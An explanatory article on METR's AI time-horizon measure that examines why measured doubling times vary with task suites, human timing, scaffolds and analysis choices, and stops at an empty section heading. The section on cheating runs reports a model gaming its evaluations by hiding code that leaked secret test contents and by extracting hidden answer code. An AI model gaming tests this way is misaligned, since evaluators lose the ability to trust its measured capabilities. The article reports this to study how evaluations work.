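# Why measured growth rates of AI task horizons differ across domains and task suites

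## What a time horizon and a doubling time are

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. It completes most tasks that are much shorter and fails most that are much longer. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the time horizon of the best available models to double, and forecasters use it to measure how fast AI is improving. Published doubling times range from under three months to over a year and a half, depending on the kind of work and on choices that researchers make.

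The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities of AI models. METR introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. The questions in an ordinary benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, so early models fail nearly all of them, later models pass nearly all of them, and the score then no longer distinguishes between models. David Rein, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) that before this work people could compare 2017 models with 2025 models only by informally judging how much harder the newer benchmarks were.

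### From timed tasks to a horizon

To measure time horizons, Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR now labels this set TH1. The easiest tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

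Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of these tasks. Each attempt is a baseline, and a task's human time is the geometric mean of its successful baselines. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein explains that some people take several times as long as others, and a single slow attempt should not dominate the result.

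AI models then attempt the same tasks, each about eight times. Each model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. The researchers count each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks that award partial scores, they set a passing threshold that represents human performance. The result for each model is a list of tasks, each with a human time and the model's success rate. The data don't include how long the model took.

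The last step is to fit a curve through that list. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's human time, and h is the model's 50% time horizon in the same unit as t. The function exp is the exponential, and log₂ is the base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. It is the drop in the log-odds of success each time the human time doubles, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Given the known human times, the fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual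 passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 23% of eight-hour tasks. The base-2 logarithms of 2 and 8 are 1 and 3, so the difference is −2, and multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2. The formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), which is 0.23. The same arithmetic gives 77% for half-hour tasks. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, passing 50% at the two-hour horizon, so the model will fail a fair number of half-hour tasks and pass some that take a full working day. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80% success, which for this model is about 24 minutes.

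Slopes from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same logarithm base. METR's research note on its modelling assumptions (2026) uses natural logarithms, which makes β about 1.44 times as large as base-2 logarithms would for the same curve, but doesn't change the horizon.

The logistic curve is also just one way to estimate the horizon. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon without it, as the human time at which a model's success rate on a given distribution of tasks crosses 50%. A model's horizon is therefore always relative to a distribution of tasks, and the same model can have a different horizon on a different distribution.

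### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

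A two-hour time horizon also does not mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs. The tasks come from a few technical fields, they have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Many two-hour jobs involve other people or have no result that a program could check. The human times come from people with little or no prior context, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the project might finish the same work much sooner.

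Even within METR's own tasks, the 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very different difficulty for the model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks the model can do, and rerunning it on a task it has failed will often not help.

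Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, cautioned in a post for METR that a time horizon of some number of hours does not mean every shorter task can be handed over to an AI. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where errors are damaging and hard to spot.

The points on the curve come from different tasks, which differ in more than length, so the curve cannot show how the risk of failure changes during any one task, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains. It can be mistaken for a survival curve because it falls as tasks get longer, but it does not give the model's chance of still being on course one or two hours into a single long task.

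### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate a growth rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. They counted a model as frontier if its horizon exceeded that of every earlier model. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means steady exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

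The two ends of the trend give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years, so the horizon doubled every six months or slightly more. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because o3 lies above it.

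Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding about the data. They are more doubtful about what a doubling means. In their reanalysis of METR's later set of 228 tasks, those that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time can hide an uneven pace of improvement in the underlying ability.

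Doubling times are easier to compare when converted to yearly growth. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/D each year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, 8 for four months, and about 10 for 3.6 months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6, roughly half, therefore roughly triples the yearly growth factor.

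### Which choices can change the doubling time

Individual horizon estimates are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR first published an estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Researchers can still get a usable growth rate from such estimates because most of the error is common to all the models. If the task set contains unusually hard tasks, for example, every model's horizon comes out too short. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it.

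The algebra takes one line. Write the trend as log₂ h = a + d/D, where d is the release date in months, D is the doubling time in months and a is a constant. Now multiply every model's horizon by the same factor c:

log₂(c·h) = log₂ c + log₂ h = (a + log₂ c) + d/D

The whole line moves up or down by log₂ c, and its slope, 1/D, stays where it was. **A choice that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only a choice whose effect grows or shrinks from older to newer models can alter it.**

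Many disputes about the method concern factors of the first sort. The logistic formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every human time were 25% longer, every horizon would be 25% longer too. Kwa expects an increase of about that size from averaging baselines with the arithmetic mean. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the whole calculation with larger errors. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

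A factor whose effect drifts over time changes the measured doubling time more when the trend covers a shorter period. Suppose some choice leaves the oldest model's horizon unchanged but doubles the newest one's, with the effect growing steadily in between. Over a span of S months, this adds one doubling, so the slope rises from 1/D to 1/D + 1/S doublings per month, where D is the original doubling time in months. If D is seven months, the measured doubling time falls to 6.4 months over a six-year span and to five months over an eighteen-month span. Trends that start in 2024 are therefore much more vulnerable to this kind of error than trends that start in 2019.

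METR found a small drifting factor in its own analysis in early 2026. A technical setting had made the fitted curves too shallow, and correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% while changing those of earlier models less. Lowering the newest points flattens the trend line, which lengthens the doubling time slightly. For example, a 20% cut that builds up over two years would lengthen a 90-day doubling time to about 94 days.

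Errors in the human times can also affect old and new models differently, because short tasks largely determine the horizons of old models and long tasks those of new ones. An error that distorts long tasks more than short ones therefore distorts the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the available data could not settle, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the human times for those tasks are too low, recent horizons are too short, and true growth is faster than the published figure. Kwa thinks errors of this kind matter little for the long-term trend, since the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But Kwa also passes on a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times rather than baselines, and that a systematic error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much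 progress sped up in 2025.

That apparent speed-up explains much of the disagreement between published figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated horizons on an enlarged task set, gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. These four doubling times correspond to yearly growth factors from about 3.6 to about 37.

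## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

In January 2026, METR replaced its task set, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR kept the same curve-fitting method and mostly the same models, but its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated yearly growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9.

### What the revision changed

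METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in TH1, edited 53 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST, a collection of technical tasks that had already supplied part of TH1. METR had left them out of the original paper, but they later passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or edited mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also gave 26 of the edited tasks a new human completion time. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

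Adding tasks to a suite changes a model's horizon only if the new tasks are harder or easier for AI than older tasks that take humans the same time. If new two-hour tasks are as hard for AI models as the old ones, the success rate at two hours stays the same, and so does the fitted curve. The doubling time also changes only if the difference in difficulty varies with task length. METR's estimates for seven models show this pattern.

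| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

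The first two rows show versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 from March and November 2023, and both horizon estimates fell. The other five models date from 2025, and their estimates all rose. These changes make the trend line steeper because they lower its start and raise its end.

Two of these models are enough to reproduce most of the effect. About 986 days separate GPT-4 0314 from Claude Opus 4.5:

TH1: log₂(289 / 5.4) = 5.74 doublings, and 986 / 5.74 ≈ 172 days per doubling

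TH1.1: log₂(320 / 3.5) = 6.51 doublings, and 986 / 6.51 ≈ 151 days per doubling

The revision added 0.77 doublings to the same period, which makes growth look faster. About four fifths of that increase (0.63 doublings) comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, the 2023 model at the start of the comparison.

METR's fitted figures of 165 and 131 days are shorter than these because METR fits its line to all the frontier models, and the line need not pass through the first and last. Starting the calculation from GPT-4 1106, released 749 days before Opus 4.5, gives 147 days on TH1 and 116 on TH1.1. Each fitted figure lies between the results from the two starting models. The starting model matters more on TH1.1 because the two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon there, so nearly all the growth comes after November 2023. The models in between also affect the line, and GPT-5's horizon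 rose much more than Opus 4.5's from TH1 to TH1.1.

When METR revised the tasks, it also changed its testing software, which explains a small part of the shifts. Chance variation between runs explains some more, and the two trend lines use slightly different sets of models. But METR tested GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software can't explain that model's drop. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, which may help to explain it. A nearly flat stretch makes it hard to locate the length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, and GPT-4's horizon is in that range on both task sets. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4 0314 on TH1.1 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, a factor of 4.3, while o3's interval spans a factor of 2.7.

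The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR computes these intervals by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, so they indicate how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. But TH1.1 overlaps heavily with TH1, keeping 155 of its tasks, most of them unedited, so the estimate should move less than it would with a completely new set. METR therefore thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of having no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

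A routine update by one organisation, within one field, shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth. Readers who find a gap that large between two published figures should consider whether the tasks explain it before concluding that AI progress differed.

METR gives the same long-run doubling time, 196 days since 2019, for both versions. This match is less reassuring than it seems because both trend lines share their first three points. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because these models would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

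### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, shortly before the revision, the essay *How to game the METR plot* criticized TH1 for having only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025.

In the essay's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. The two-to-four-hour range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. METR's fitted curve gave the model a horizon of 59 minutes. The author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity because those skills can be used to cause harm. If so, the horizon partly reflected Anthropic's policy on cybersecurity.

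Task length doubles twice between one and four hours, so TH1 had about seven tasks per doubling in this range. Moving the fitted curve one doubling to the right, with its slope unchanged, adds about seven expected passes, so passing one more task lengthens the horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. A commenter on the essay cites scores that fit this estimate. Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, a difference of eight or nine tasks out of 170, and the horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice as long.

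A 10% error matters a lot when comparing two neighbouring models, but very little for a trend over several years. Lengthening the Opus 4.5 horizon by 10% would shorten the two-point doubling time on TH1 from 172 days to about 168. METR resamples the tasks to account for larger errors of this kind, and growth is still exponential when it does. Growth on TH1 is fast but its rate is poorly known, since the doubling-time interval of 129 to 211 days corresponds to growth by a factor of between 3.3 and 7.1 a year.

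Redrawing the tasks can't address the essay's other worry, that developers may train models on the kinds of tasks in the collection. Every random redraw contains the same kinds of tasks, so it would show the same growth. METR has published a description of each HCAST task, so a developer could buy or generate training data on the same topics. METR keeps some tasks private, which prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still train it on similar problems. The essay argues that developers want these skills anyway, and notes that OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at some of them, but it does not accuse anyone of training for METR's chart. If developers concentrated on these skills more with each generation of models, horizons on the suite would grow faster than horizons on other work.

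A co-author of the original METR paper disputed parts of the essay in the comments but agreed on this general point. The co-author put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of their list of reasons why people overrate or misread time horizons.

The essay also suggested that the exponential trend was almost built into the method. Its author recovered the trend from overall accuracy alone, using a logistic curve with a fixed slope. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that a quite different curve produces the same trend, and another commenter found a similar trend without assuming any overall curve. The employee attributed the exponential to the spread of task lengths. Each doubling of human time contains roughly the same number of tasks, and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, so the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The essay's author moved towards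 accepting that the choice of curve didn't matter, then asked what could have broken the trend and guessed that several months without progress would have. Progress could have stalled like that, so the trend is still a finding about AI models.

In the comments, the essay's author doubted that success rates fall steadily with human time once tasks take longer than a minute. Another commenter removed the set of very short tasks and refitted the line. Average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 when the short tasks were included, but the share of the variation that human time explained dropped from 83% to 51%. A METR researcher pointed out that a narrower range of lengths automatically lowers this share. If every task took 47 minutes, for example, length would explain nothing. Even so, about half the variation in difficulty among the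 longer tasks comes from something other than their length, so two sets of tasks with the same human times can give different horizons.

### How METR times people

The human times also contain errors. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.

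A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so one unusually fast or slow person can noticeably shift the human time. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead. Some of these figures are estimates of how long the task would take, and others are times that METR recorded while checking that the task worked.

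The missing timings are concentrated among the longest tasks. In TH1, METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and only estimates for the other 8. In TH1.1, it had measured times for 5 of 31 such tasks, and only estimates for the other 26. The horizons of 2026 models depend on these long tasks.

Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and some would probably fail. Lee also expects METR to struggle to recruit for such tasks, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on one.

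### How errors in human times affect the trend

METR's standard analysis treats the time a human takes on each task as exact. In a reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The increase was modest because the limited number of tasks had already made the intervals wide. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the reanalysis.

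Failed human attempts made a larger difference. METR leaves them out of the average, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2 hours and 50 minutes. Counting the third attempt as eight hours raises the mean to four hours, and that person would have needed more than eight to finish. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, model horizons rose by 28–47%.

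This correction makes models look more capable but hardly changes how fast they improve. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the growth between them would increase by only 0.2 doublings. Over the 986 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, that would shorten a 131-day doubling time to about 128 days.

A larger effect could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If the people who attempted the longest tasks work twice as fast as those who attempted the shortest, correcting for this would add one doubling over the 986 days and reduce the doubling time from 131 days to about 116. METR's software contractors have more experience than the others, so skill does vary across the suite, but it is not known whether it also varies with task length.

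Errors in the estimated times could have the opposite effect. If experts overestimate the longest tasks by 50% and the shorter times are right, recent horizons are up to 50% too long. Correcting for that would remove almost 0.6 doublings and raise the doubling time from 131 days to about 142. Neither error is known to exist. Based on these two calculations, a bias would have to be quite large and grow steadily with task length to change the trend since 2023 by a tenth.

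### The sixteen-hour ceiling

The more pressing problem in 2026 was that models had nearly reached the limit of what TH1.1 could measure. Its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Without enough failures among the long tasks, METR can't put a firm upper limit on the horizon.

The additional long tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the intervals for a while. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. The interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some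 of the time and four reliably.

That interval is wide enough to change a measured growth rate substantially. Opus 4.6 came out about 1,060 days after GPT-4 0314. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the two-point doubling time on TH1.1 is 138 days. It is 163 days if the horizon is 5.3 hours, and 104 days if it is 66 hours. The slope of a line fitted to all the frontier models would also change, but by less.

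METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, which then stood at about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20. That is far more than the 10% per task in the middle of TH1, because few hard tasks remained to constrain the curve. The estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the speed-up was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) likewise warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated.

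In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model on that chart. A fitted trend that includes TH1.1 horizons above 16 hours therefore partly reflects the limits of the tasks.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a suite with longer tasks added. The post's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones,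 along with some that are more open-ended. Models did worse on the tasks that called for judgment.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon of frontier models doubles about every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This doubling time falls between the 131 days that METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023 and the 89 days it found for models since 2024, so it gives no clear sign that growth has sped up or slowed down since the January revision.

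A rough check against TH1.1 gives a similar rate. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5.3 hours, came out 361 days before METR's post. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has since doubled 2.9 times. That gives a doubling time of 124 days, which is somewhat too long because GPT-6 Astra came out before the post. But the two horizons come from different task sets. In January, a change of tasks shifted GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, and an error of that size in either direction would turn 124 days into 102 or 159.

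The level is high compared with recent forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had called that forecast much too conservative. Lee wrote in April that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, but they reached them in 2026.

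The reliability of the 40-hour figure depends on the human times behind it. Cotra calculated that the growth rate of 2019 to 2025 would have produced a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, so GPT-6 Astra is about one doubling ahead of that trend. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error in human times that moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is slightly larger than that lead. Such an error distorts the growth rate when the earlier horizons are based largely on timed attempts and the latest ones on estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks are twice what people would really need, the lead disappears, and if they are half, it is two doublings. Timing several people on even a few of the week-long tasks would narrow that range considerably.

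## Choosing the agent set-up

A time horizon describes a model together with the software and limits of the test. Even with the same tasks and human completion times, a model's horizon can vary with its scaffold, its tools, how much text it may produce, and how the testers treat runs that involve cheating.

### What the testers decide

METR first tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, which do not count towards the result. Its staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run every task in the main set six times independently, limiting the time and the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each run. Afterwards they check the runs for cheating, using language models, keyword searches and their own reading, and check whether the model had enough tokens.

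The number of runs matters least, because extra runs make a success rate more precise without biasing the trend. If a model passes a task half the time, six runs measure that rate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, but such errors largely cancel over 228 tasks. The rule for combining the runs matters more. METR uses the average success rate, but if a single success were enough to pass a task, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a far longer horizon, because it solved many of the longest software tasks only some of the time.

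The choice of scaffold also affects what the trend means. METR picks a scaffold for each model, so its trend includes improvements in scaffolds as well as models. Using one fixed scaffold would isolate improvements in the models, but it would disadvantage any model it didn't suit. Public leaderboards often mix scaffolds from many teams, which makes their trends even harder to interpret.

### The same tasks on two testing systems

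When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also moved its tests from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of the move, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon on Inspect (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | −0.62 |
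| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | −0.10 |

METR checked these differences with a paired t-test, which compares a model's success rates on the same task in the two systems, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better on Vivaria. The 34% gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. A few runs can change a model's horizon that much because TH1 has so few tasks of two hours or more.

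The gap is not explained by a small group of faulty tasks. Average scores were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and higher on Inspect for 31. The difference was significant for only three tasks. METR examined the tasks with the largest differences and found no systematic pattern.

By the rule from the first section, the move can change the doubling time only if it affected older and newer models differently. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, which came out about 560 days later, the doubling time is 113 days on Vivaria and 102 on Inspect. A straight line fitted to all five models gives 122 and 105 days. Growth looks somewhat faster on Inspect, but most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, and the changes in the four later models alternate between increases and decreases. Five models are too few to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

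A second comparison makes a large change in the trend's slope less likely. METR ran three models on the TH1.1 tasks in both systems, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both. GPT-4o's was 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. With the old tasks, o3 had done worse on Inspect. The move to Inspect seems to have added noise to individual horizons and, at most, slightly changed the trend's slope.

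The scaffold's effect may vary by developer. The two models that did significantly better on Vivaria are both from OpenAI, and the other three are from Anthropic. A scaffold that favors one developer's models can change the measured growth rate when the lead passes from one company to another. METR's trend since 2023 started with OpenAI's GPT-4 and, as of January 2026, ended with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. If a new scaffold shortened every OpenAI horizon by 20% and left Anthropic's unchanged, it would add 0.32 doublings between the two models, enough to reduce a doubling time of 131 days to about 126.

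### Scaffolds from the developers

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and tuned them to their own models. If these tools greatly lengthened the horizons of recent models, METR's figures would understate recent growth, because models from 2023 had no such tools.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this on the new task suite. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. At each step, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, then takes the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start extra copies of itself to search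 code or plan. Both commercial tools come with much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's scaffolds. The researcher repeatedly resampled the data at random and recalculated the horizons. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were practically even. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, a difference that favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier, less formal tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

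The transcripts suggest that one reason is that developers build these tools mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run with nobody watching. With Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, though there was no user. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, found its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task with a limit on how many times it could query a function, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in several runs on a script that never printed the answers.

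METR's adaptations of the two tools were rough, and the scoring code sometimes rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, though the researcher corrected these errors. GPT-5 may also work less well with Codex than GPT-5-Codex, a version that OpenAI trained for that tool, but the researcher doubted that this version would more than double the horizon. Even if the newest model's horizon doubled and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time since 2023 would only fall from 131 days to about 116.

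Commenters on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* disagreed about whether the finding holds for later models. One wrote that people generally think GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also do better in Codex than elsewhere, and another replied by citing METR's tests. But those tests covered few of the models in question, so while they are good evidence that scaffolds did not distort the trend up to late 2025, they are weaker evidence about 2026.

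METR also has preliminary results that suggest Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 with Triframe, which METR first developed for OpenAI's o1-preview. Testing every model with the same scaffold would therefore favour one company's models. Choosing the scaffold for each model reduces that bias but leaves more to the testers' judgment.

### Runs that cheat

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, how it treated cheating mattered more than any difference between scaffolds. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with ReAct. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the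 expected answer.

METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in three ways. The last column below shows the doubling time each result would imply, starting from GPT-4 0314's horizon of 3.5 minutes and using the 1,200 days between GPT-4's release and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Two-point doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 158 days |
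| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 117 days |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given | under 99 days |

The results for one model and one set of runs differ by a factor of more than 24. The doubling times correspond to yearly growth by factors of about 5, 9 and 13. METR does not regard any of the three horizons as a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure probably makes the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success makes the horizon too long unless the model could have solved all of them. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most constrain the horizon estimate, and the top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding also assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, although cheating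 can raise its score more on the hard ones.

The rule also affects whether GPT-5.6 Sol is included in the trend line. Its time horizon of 11.3 hours is just below the roughly 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so it does not count as a frontier model and has no effect on the trend. If its horizon were instead measured at 71 hours or more, it would become the newest point on the line and pull the line upwards.

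If newer models cheat more, the standard rule shortens recent horizons more than old ones and makes growth look slower. Cheating that reviewers miss would instead make growth look faster, because those runs count as passes. METR also believes that scaffold prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat, so two testers could find different cheating rates for the same model.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. METR's reasoning is sensible for a safety assessment but circular for estimating growth, because a judgment based partly on the trend can't serve as evidence for it.

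### Token budgets

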